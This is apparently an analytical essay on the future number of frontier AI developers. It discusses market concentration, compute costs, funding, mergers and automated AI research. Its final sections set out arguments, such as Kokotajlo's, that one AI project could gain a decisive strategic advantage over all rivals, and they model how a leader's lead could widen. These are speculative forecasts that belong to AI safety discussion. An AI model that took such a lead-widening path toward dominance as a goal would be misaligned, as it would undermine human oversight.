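# Will there be fewer or more frontier AI developers after transformative AI?

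## What counts as a frontier competitor, and how many there are now

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. People in the field call the leading edge of AI capabilities the frontier, and they worry about competition there because a company with rivals close behind is less able to stop and test what it has built. Whether the group shrinks or grows as AI becomes more powerful therefore affects how carefully developers will build the most powerful systems.

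The period in question runs from transformative AI to superintelligence, though neither milestone has a sharp threshold. Transformative AI can do most economically valuable work, including most AI research, and so could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could replace most accountants, programmers and machine-learning researchers would qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Its lead over people in mathematics, engineering, strategy and almost every other field would be like the lead chess programs already have in chess.

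### The vocabulary of a race

A frontier developer is an organization whose best model is no more than a stated number of months behind the most capable model in existence. Anyone using the term has to give the number, because it determines which organizations count. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was nearly eight months behind the leader in August 2026, so it counts under a twelve-month limit but not under a six-month one.

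Calendar lag and capability gap both measure how far a follower is behind the leader. Calendar lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If the leader has a model in June and a rival matches it in December, the lag is six months. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities at one moment, measured in months of progress at the pace that held before AI systems took over AI research. The two figures are close today but would diverge if progress sped up. If the leader improved ten times as fast as before and the follower stayed six months behind, the calendar lag would still be six months, but the capability gap would be sixty months.

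Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent frontier developers. It can happen through a merger, a bankruptcy or a state takeover, or when one developer pulls so far ahead that its rivals fall outside the limit, even if they stay in business. Diffusion is the spread of frontier capability to more developers. A recent example is Thinking Machines, an American start-up. Its first two models on the main capability index date from July 2026, and the better one was already within ten months of the leader.

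Race pressure is what a developer expects to lose to rivals by slowing down for safety. A company that spends two more months testing a model before release can expect to lose its lead if the nearest rival is seven weeks behind, but almost nothing if that rival is two years behind.

### Companies, projects and blocs

The count also depends on the unit, which is usually the company. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from early that year, ranks five companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

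Counting independent projects can give a different number from counting companies. A company with two teams training separate frontier models has two projects, while a developer that rents its computers from a rival is independent only as long as the rival keeps renting to it. FutureSearch points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both run on other companies' hardware, whereas Google has its own chips and needs no outside cloud. Google also sells a competitor's model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google Cloud as one of the places to buy Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model. If projects must be independent of rivals to count, the five companies amount to fewer than five projects.

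The largest unit that can count as one competitor is a bloc, meaning a state or group of allied states together with its developers. Two blocs currently matter, those of the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on a common scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

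### The Herfindahl index and the effective number of competitors

A plain head count gives a giant and a minnow the same weight. Economists correct for this with the Herfindahl index (in full, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, on the index. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of competitors, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. If one of four firms holds 70 percent of the market and the others hold 10 percent each, the index is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200, and the effective number falls from 4 to 1.9. United States antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800, or fewer than about five and a half effective firms, as highly concentrated.

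In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain with data to July 2026, Akimitsu (2026) applies the index to the organizations that produce frontier models. The score by developer is about 490 for 2025, which is equivalent to roughly 20 effective developers (10,000 ÷ 490). The score by country is about 5,539 for 2026, or roughly 1.8 effective countries (10,000 ÷ 5,539).

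The country figure is the less reliable of the two because it comes from a part-year with only 23 models, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. The last full year, 2025, looks a little less concentrated. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample (48 percent), and American organizations released 68 (41 percent). Those two shares give a concentration index of about 4,040, and the remaining 17 models can add at most about a hundred points, so the effective number of countries was around 2.4 or 2.5.

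A deeper limitation of both figures, for anyone interested in a race, is that they count model releases. An organization that publishes six middling models gets six times the weight of one that publishes a single record-breaking model. China released more of the 2025 models than the United States did, but no Chinese model has held the top score at any point since 2023. The figure of twenty effective developers shows that many organizations can train and publish a serious model, but it isn't evidence that twenty are near the frontier.

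Akimitsu also measures use on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many different models. The index there stood at 1,149 on 20 July 2026, or almost nine effective providers, and Chinese developers received about 66 percent of the traffic. These figures cover one platform on one day, and popularity is again different from closeness to the frontier.

In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a far smaller number, putting the market for frontier systems at "three—maybe three and a half—players". They deny that this makes it a natural monopoly, partly because a latecomer can match a leading model cheaply. Their estimate is compatible with a count of twenty because the two figures measure different things. The smaller one is closer to what one needs for assessing race pressure, provided it is clear how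 close to the frontier a developer must be to count.

### The field in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from more than fifty standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score per model, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The table below uses each developer's best score as of 2 August 2026. The fourth column gives the number of months since the record first rose above that score. It measures the lag this way because nobody can know how long a developer will take to match today's record until it does. The last column gives the capability gap, which is the developer's shortfall in points converted into months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Both columns are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

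| Developer | Best model | Score | Months since the record passed this level | Capability gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
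| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 |

With a limit of three months behind the leader, there were two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. With a limit of six months there were four, two American and two Chinese. With a limit of twelve months there were eleven, or ten if measured by the capability gap, because MiniMax is right at the limit. Nvidia and the French company Mistral were about sixteen and nineteen months behind. If blocs are counted instead of developers, there was one competitor at three months (the United States) and two at six or twelve months (the United States and China).

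Google surprisingly ranks fifth, outside the six-month limit. This is partly measurement error, since Epoch's 90 percent intervals are 152.5 to 157.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 154.6 to 158.3 for Alibaba's model, so their order is uncertain. But it is mostly timing. Google had released nothing stronger since February, and a developer between flagship releases looks further behind than it is.

Such a picture goes out of date quickly. Within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, Google released three new Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index on 26 November and called the frontier a "two-horse race". Other measures make that hard to accept. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival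 composite of tests, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 professional tasks.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings, has Google's Gemini models in the top three places on Arena for 16 to 22 November. Arena is a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, twenty-second. IT之家 warns that the votes record what people like rather than what a model can do, so Arena is the weakest of the four as evidence about the frontier. Even without Arena's results, Google belongs back inside a three-month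 limit, which makes three frontier competitors, with Meta a possible fourth.

### How often the lead changes

The top models have been close together for over two years. Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it on 29 February 2024. From then to June 2026, seventeen models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

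Those are changes of model, and OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. Grouped by company, Epoch AI's list of records shows nine handovers between February 2024 and June 2026, all among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held the record for about 670 of the roughly 830 days, Anthropic for about 124 and Google for 39. The Herfindahl index for those shares of time is about 6,700, or 1.5 effective leaders. The lead was therefore contestable, but OpenAI usually held it. Globaia, a website that charts the same index as Epoch AI, shows twelve handovers between labs from March 2023 to the current high of 174, which suggests that the pace has not slowed since June.

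Some of these changes in the lead are noise. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record by about 0.3 points, but the uncertainty on each score was several points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top and says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant ones. Past scores also shift slightly whenever new tests are added to the index. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would inflate some scores.

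Another problem is that leaderboards mostly rank models the public can use, while the most capable model may be unreleased. Parekh, reading values off a chart OpenAI published in November, puts an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.73 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 on a measure of prediction error where lower is better. If other companies also hold back models, the gaps between companies could be larger or smaller than public results suggest.

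### The question at two dates

We can't tell much about a race from the number of competitors unless we also know how far apart they are. Three developers a month apart are in a close race, but if the leader is two years ahead of the second, it is hardly in a race at all, even though a Herfindahl index of the three developers' releases could be the same in both cases.

The question is therefore whether there will be fewer or more competitors shortly before somebody builds superintelligence than when transformative AI arrives, and whether those that remain will be closer together or further apart. To answer this, we need to count the companies, projects and blocs within a stated limit of the leader at both times, and measure the gap between the leader and its nearest follower. We should measure that gap in both calendar time and capability, because the same four developers could stay within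 six months of the leader even when six months covers what would take years at today's speed.

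## The cost of compute and how many developers can pay it

Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a developer has to pay for most of them before the model earns anything. This is a fixed cost, meaning it is the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a billion. If the fixed cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the revenue available to pay for it, some developers will have to leave the frontier, even if they are as competent as those that stay.

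### A model of how many firms survive

Economists have a simple model of this, called free entry. Let S be what customers spend on frontier models in a year, F the yearly fixed cost of staying at the frontier, and N the number of firms, all equal. Each firm takes in S/N. In the standard version, firms choose how much to sell and the price adjusts, and each firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after running costs, because extra rivals push the price down towards those costs. Each firm therefore earns S/N × 1/N, or S/N², before it pays F. Firms keep entering as long as S/N² covers F, so the number that survives is

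N = √(S/F)

Suppose that S is $400bn and F is $25bn, figures chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Four firms would each take in $100bn and keep a quarter of it, which exactly covers the fixed cost. A fifth firm would cut each firm's revenue to $80bn and its margin to a fifth. Each would then keep $16bn, which is less than the fixed cost, so one firm would have to leave the market.

| Case | Market revenue (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms that survive |
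|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $400bn | $25bn | 4 |
| Revenue and cost both ten times higher | $4,000bn | $250bn | 4 |
| Only revenue ten times higher | $4,000bn | $25bn | about 13 |
| Revenue twice as high, cost ten times higher | $800bn | $250bn | fewer than 2 |

The number of frontier developers depends only on the ratio of revenue to cost, which has to quadruple for the number of developers to double. Transformative AI could raise revenue enormously without adding developers if costs rose in proportion.

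### When spending buys quality

Firms often choose their fixed cost, as the economist John Sutton pointed out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), whereas the table takes that cost as given. Some sunk costs (costs a firm can't recover by leaving the market) are exogenous, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, so a growing market has room for more factories. Others are endogenous, such as research or advertising, which firms buy to beat each other. A larger market makes a better product worth more, so every firm spends more on quality, and F rises with S.

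The free-entry model can include this choice. Let β describe how steeply cost rises with quality, so that doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by 2 to the power β. Each firm raises its quality until a further dollar of spending would earn back only a dollar. Combining that condition with free entry gives

(N − 1)²/N = β/2

Market size no longer appears in the equation. If doubling quality multiplies costs by about 23 (β = 4.5), the market supports four firms whether customers spend $400bn or $4,000bn. If it multiplies costs by only four (β = 2), the market supports between two and three firms, and if it multiplies them by about a thousand (β = 10), almost seven. The market supports fewer firms when extra spending improves quality more easily, because each firm can then threaten to outspend the rest.

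### Training costs and revenue in 2026

Frontier AI looks much more like Sutton's endogenous case than like a market with a fixed entry fee. Developers buy more compute because a better model wins customers. *Neural Network Effects*, an INET summary by the economist Anton Korinek of his working paper with Jai Vipra, reports that the compute in frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over the fifteen years to 2024. GPT-4 cost more than $100m to train, and Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1bn.

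Spending on data centres has grown as well. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $130.65bn of capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to West's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. By late November, the four companies planned to spend more than $760bn for the year, according to *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. Only part of this spending counts as F in the model, since the companies also use the same data centres to answer customers' queries and host other companies' software.

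Revenue has risen too. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic took in $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5bn in the same months of 2025. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50bn a year in October, and the company expected $70bn by the end of December. The OpenAI figures are less certain because *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) attributes them to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters.

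So cost and revenue have risen together, as in the second row of the table, though Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its computing costs. The company spent nearly $9bn on computing in the first half of 2026 and about $5bn in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). As a share of revenue, that spending fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent, which would leave room for more firms if it continued across the industry. But Anthropic has also committed to spending far more. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece that quotes the filing, puts its infrastructure deals at $657bn, of which it can't cancel $498bn. That $498bn is more than seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

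Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $118bn a year. If we take Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $20bn a year as the fixed cost, the formula gives a rough estimate of 2.4 firms today. This is probably too low, because the revenue excludes Google and all other developers, and the cost includes answering queries as well as training.

### What happened in chip manufacturing

The number of companies making the most advanced computer chips has fallen in a similar way. Each generation of chips has smaller components and needs a more expensive factory. Around 2001, roughly 26 companies could make leading-edge logic chips, at the generation the industry calls 130 nanometres. A few years later, about 14 could make them at 65 nanometres. Six companies eventually reached the 14 to 16 nanometre generation: Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. GlobalFoundries abandoned 7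 nanometres in 2018, and since then only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have competed at the leading edge.

Rising costs, the usual explanation, account for only part of the fall. The cost of a leading factory rose from roughly $2bn to $20bn over the period, while worldwide chip sales grew about four and a half times. According to the free-entry formula, those changes would have reduced the number of firms from 26 to about 17. The rest of the fall had other causes. Makers of phones and servers wanted the newest generation of chips and paid little for the one before. Manufacturers with more orders also learned faster how to avoid defects. And leaving was easy, because a company that stopped manufacturing could still design its chips and pay TSMC to make them, as AMD now does.

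Similarly, an AI developer that stops training frontier models can build its products on another company's. But the chip industry took nearly twenty years to shrink this far. If superintelligence follows transformative AI within two or three years, most developers would spend that period with the data centres and contracts they had at the start. Who could raise money beforehand would then matter more than developers gradually dropping out.

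### The case that the market will tip

Korinek and Vipra doubted that the competition they saw in 2024 would last. That October, fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and by some accounts the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. The free-entry formula overestimates how many developers such a market can support, because it assumes that a firm with few rivals keeps a healthy margin. When firms with near-identical products cut prices down to running costs, none of them earns back its fixed cost, and they survive only as long as investors cover the loss.

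INET's summary describes several advantages for whoever is ahead. A large developer spreads the cost of training over more queries and can adapt one model to many industries, from copyediting to medical diagnosis. Early leaders have also tied up scarce chips, data and researchers. The market could then tip, with a modest lead growing until one or a few firms held nearly all of it. Better models attract users, whose data improves the models further, and customers used to one system are reluctant to switch. The leader might also use its AI to build the next generation sooner. Korinek and Vipra also worry about cloud companies that own stakes in developers, since they could deny computing power to rival developers.

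No single company has come to dominate the market so far, and customers have been fairly willing to switch. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue still grew thirteenfold in a year. This is some evidence against lock-in, at least among the programmers and businesses that buy most of what Anthropic sells. It is weaker evidence about whether the cost of training limits the number of developers, because the companies gaining ground had investors willing to fund almost any expense.

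### The reply from fast following

Goldstein and Salib think it is a mistake to compare the frontier AI industry to natural monopolies, such as nineteenth-century railroads. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. They accept that frontier models are expensive to train and cheap to run, but they name three features of the industry that make monopoly unlikely or less harmful.

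Fast following is the factor most directly related to cost. Performance rises with training compute according to a power law, so doubling it takes several orders of magnitude more compute, and a rival that spends much less ends up with a model that is only slightly worse. Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance over time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5m, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had cost, and V3 was the better model. The $5m excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that the GPT-4 figure also excludes OpenAI's research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's run without redoing the research behind it.

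The cost of following depends heavily on how far behind the follower is willing to be. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability halves every eight months and that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. If both trends hold, a follower twelve months behind pays an eighth of the leader's current bill, and one six months behind pays about 35 percent. With the $25bn used earlier, that is roughly $3bn a year and $9bn a year respectively, so far more companies can afford to follow at twelve months than at six.

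The shift to reinforcement learning weakens the argument from user data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers, and the developer reinforces whatever reasoning succeeded. Progress depends on building good practice problems, and having more users helps little. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that data from people could matter again, for instance if a model learned an electrician's work by directing a human over video. Their argument against the data loop is strong, but reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so cost remains a barrier.

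The remaining question is whether concentration would do any harm. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to push them but keep enough profit to reward success. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be close to this point, with a few leaders making temporary profits until followers compete them away. Their argument is about prices and quality, so someone who fears that developers are moving too fast to test their systems could accept it and still see the extra innovation as harmful.

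They also argue that training costs are small relative to the market. OpenAI expected more than $13bn in revenue in 2025, while training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1bn and running its models perhaps $5bn. But even a modest fixed cost can limit a market to a few firms. With S at $13bn and F at $1bn, the free-entry formula gives 3.6 firms, which happens to be very close to their own count.

Their picture of a competitive future has the same problem. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10tn in revenue and a profit margin of about 1 percent, because competition has driven prices down almost to running costs. Each company would then make $100bn a year in profit. If that profit has to pay for training, the four can stay at the frontier only while training costs each of them less than $100bn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already plan to spend an average of $190bn each on capital projects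 this year, though much of that isn't for training.

### Second best when the best model does the research

Fast following works because many customers don't need the best model. If a cheaper model can process a company's invoices without mistakes, the company gains nothing by paying more for one that can also prove theorems. Transformative AI would do a lot of work like this, and followers could keep competing for it.

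AI research is different because it produces the next model. A developer has a strong reason to use its most capable system for this research, and it doesn't have to sell that system to anyone. Its rivals would then be doing their own research with weaker systems. If this sped up progress, a rival that stayed the same number of months behind would be much further behind in capability.

Fast following also depends on the leader's discoveries spreading to other companies. Training costs fall partly because researchers find better methods, and followers learn many of these from published papers or from people they hire. If AI systems inside one company make the discoveries, followers may not be able to learn them in either way. But followers would have automated researchers too and might find the same methods themselves, in which case their costs could fall faster than they do now. The relative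 size of these two effects matters more than current prices, but nobody has yet been able to observe it.

Sutton's formula implies that the market has room for almost seven firms if customers pay for performance and doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute. But if a small advantage in research ability leads to a large advantage in the next model's earnings, doubling a model's value might take only four times the compute. The number of firms would then fall to between two and three.

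Followers' success could even reduce the number of frontier developers, because the ordinary work they win at low prices would otherwise have helped to pay for the leaders' next models. Overall, the likely result is a market with many sellers of good AI but fewer developers close to the best, so the number of sellers is a poor guide to consolidation at the frontier.

### Mergers and dependence so far

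The developers that have disappeared were mostly small. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026), an opinion column, lists several that larger companies absorbed by licensing their technology and hiring their staff, which helps the buyer avoid antitrust review. In 2024, Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection for $650m and hired its chief executive. Google made similar deals with Character.AI for $2.7bn and the coding start-up Windsurf for $2.4bn, and Amazon made one with Adept. None of the four had ever held the lead, so the deals removed possible entrants without changing which developers were at the frontier.

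Elon Musk's companies have merged on a far larger scale, but with little effect on the number of frontier developers. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI and may now merge with the carmaker Tesla, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *SpaceX и Tesla рассматривают возможность объединения компаний*. Musk confirmed in October that both boards had formed committees to consider the merger, and said there was "a lot to be gained from cooperating on developing superintelligence software", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk’s plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). Hindustan Times' *SpaceX and Tesla Close In on Merger to Consolidate Musk’s Empire* reports, from people familiar with the talks, that the two companies, worth about $3.4tn together, could agree on an all-stock merger around the end of the year. Neither deal joins two frontier developers. If anything,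 a richer parent makes it easier for xAI, which was nearly eight months behind the leader in August, to keep competing.

SpaceX also rents computing power to other AI companies, and Anthropic's filing names it as a supplier. Anthropic therefore relies on the owner of a direct competitor, as well as on Amazon and Microsoft. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) draws on a 2025 report by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency. It argues that when a cloud company takes a stake in a developer, the deal ties the developer to a firm it might otherwise displace. Amazon, for one, has a strong reason to keep Anthropic going rather than cut it off, because its stake in Anthropic added $16.8bn to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. But if one developer's AI began to pull ahead, its suppliers would have to decide whether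 renting out their computers was still worth more to them than using the computers themselves.

### What a fall in AI shares could do

On 19 November, Anthropic became the first leading developer of language models to sell shares to the public. It raised a record $81.3bn, and sold another $26bn of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. The company received about $105bn of the total, and existing shareholders received the rest. That $105bn would pay for five years of computing at the third-quarter rate, but it is only about a fifth of what the company has irrevocably committed to spend.

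Investors were already nervous. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mainly technology shares, fell 6.4 percent on 5 November. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2tn in early October, but after the drop they were discussing $1.1tn to $1.3tn, according to The Paypers. The wider Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4tn in a single week, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026), and a fund of chip-company shares stood 42 percent below its summer peak. By 26 November, Anthropic was trading below its offer price, but it had completed the largest flotation in history during a slump, which suggests that the leading developers could still raise money. A start-up without Anthropic's revenue would have found that much harder.

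Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that an AI bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026). In an AI bust, companies with steady profits from other businesses could buy the rest at fire-sale prices. Wheeler had already warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025).

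The weakness in this argument is that the likely buyers could also lose heavily in a bust. Early in the November slump, the economist Paul Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 percent from their peak and that insuring AI companies' bonds against default had become much more expensive. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by West expect big technology companies to spend nearly $3tn through 2028 and to generate only half of that in cash. Many of these companies also own shares in the developers they would be rescuing, so a collapse would reduce their own wealth. A bust severe enough to bring down a leading developer might leave few companies able to buy it.

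OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers in August, have no profitable parent company to support them through a long slump, while Google and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue. If a larger company absorbed either OpenAI or Anthropic, the frontier would lose a leader, and Google or Microsoft would probably come out stronger. Models that developers have already published would remain available even if those developers went bankrupt, and Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that others could build on them after a crash. Many organizations would then still have capable AI, but this wouldn't give them the money to train the next frontier model.

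## Automated research and the size of the leader's lead

Once AI does much of the research, the leader may pull further ahead of other developers that can also afford to train frontier models. The size of its lead will depend on how much automated research speeds up progress and how soon the followers get the same speed-up.

### How better models could produce better models

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the mechanism in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a developer whose AI systems can do all the research and engineering needed to build new AI systems, but whose stock of chips is fixed. Any further progress then has to come from software, which here means everything except hardware: training algorithms, model architecture, data, and the tools a model works with.

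Suppose a developer's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. The researchers find a better way to train models and a way to run them with less compute, which together make the software twice as efficient. The same chips can now run 20,000 researchers, or 10,000 that are more capable, and this stronger workforce starts on the next improvement.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the software efficiency of language models was already doubling about every six months with people doing the research. They chose six months as a compromise between two figures. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, but that figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The cost of running a model halved in about four months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

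But ideas also get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the one before. Eth and Davidson describe the balance between these two effects with a parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

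Once AI systems do the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the rate at which research gets done. But total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to produce the next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. This is less than 1 whenever r is above 1, so progress accelerates.

| r | Growth in total research needed per doubling | Time each doubling takes compared with the last |
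|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7-fold | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | 2-fold | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.8-fold | 11 percent less |
| 3.6 | 1.2-fold | 39 percent less |

If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took a month, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) would take a little over six months, compared with ten months if each doubling took a month.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. If software doubles every six months and research effort doubles every year, for example, r is 2. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. The data are rough because research effort is measured by the number of human researchers, and the doubling times for training efficiency range from 25 days in the video game Dota to 16 months in image recognition.

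In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden use a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The loop would slow down over time at the bottom of that range and keep accelerating at the top. They estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that it will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

### What happens to a four-month lead

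The parameter r describes a single developer, so even a confident estimate of it wouldn't settle how far apart two developers will be. Take a follower four months behind a leader whose research becomes four times as fast. If the follower continues at the old pace, the leader makes four months of old-pace progress every month and the follower makes one, so the capability gap widens by three months every month. After six months it is

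4 + 3 × 6 = 22 months

of old-pace progress. The calendar lag is also 22 months, because the follower is still moving at the old pace.

If the follower repeats the leader's path four months later, the capability gap widens for only four months, to 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 months, and stays there once the follower speeds up too. The calendar lag remains four months throughout. If both developers speed up on the same day, perhaps because a discovery leaks immediately, the capability gap stays at four months and the calendar lag shrinks to one month.

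| Who speeds up fourfold | Gap at the start | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 4 | 22 | 40 | 40 months |
| The follower, four months after the leader | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 months |
| Both at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 month |

A 16-month gap is large but conceivable. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, it equals nearly 19 points, slightly less than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

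The capability gap settles at 16 months only because the leader's pace stops rising. A follower that repeats the leader's path four months later is always behind by the progress the leader made in the last four months. If the leader's pace doubled every four months, the capability gap would also double every four months, even though the calendar lag stayed at four months.

### Whether a constant lag can be decisive

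In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this point to argue that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, even if AI improved gradually. Many people thought gradual improvement would keep several projects close together, so that none would gain such a lead. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

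His argument assumes that power depends on the difference in technology, however few months it represents. Industrial countries a few decades ahead of others could defeat much larger populations. If technological progress ran ten times faster, a thirty-year lead would take three years to build, and at a hundred times the speed it would take less than four months. AI developers are already separated by lags of that length, so an ordinary lead could become decisive without any sudden jump.

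In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons to expect a more even contest. He thinks that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, people will have built slightly worse ones that are already transforming the economy. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The leader would then face rivals that have strong AI of their own and, combined, much more money and hardware than the leader.

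Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks progress comes from many small improvements that firms copy, buy and sell, so one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. If he is right, followers speed up almost as soon as the leader does, and their lag in calendar time shrinks as progress accelerates.

Hanson's argument is weaker if companies keep their AI systems' discoveries secret. Christiano's is weaker if AI research is automated well before most other work, because rivals would then have less time to equip themselves. Kokotajlo's argument requires the follower's lag in calendar time to stay roughly constant, which depends on the cause of the lag. Better software can't much shorten the wait for a data centre, but a follower that hasn't found the right training method could use its own automated researchers to find it sooner.

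The size of the lead matters as well. A company with GPT-5 in a world where everyone else had Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have made a lot of money, but it couldn't have dominated its rivals by force. A four-month lead therefore looks decisive only if progress speeds up far more than fourfold, or if a modest gap matters much more near superintelligence than it does today.

### How compute limits the loop

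Automated AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If a developer has ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips for experiments, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips, while if it is one, extra researchers always help, but each adds less than the one before.

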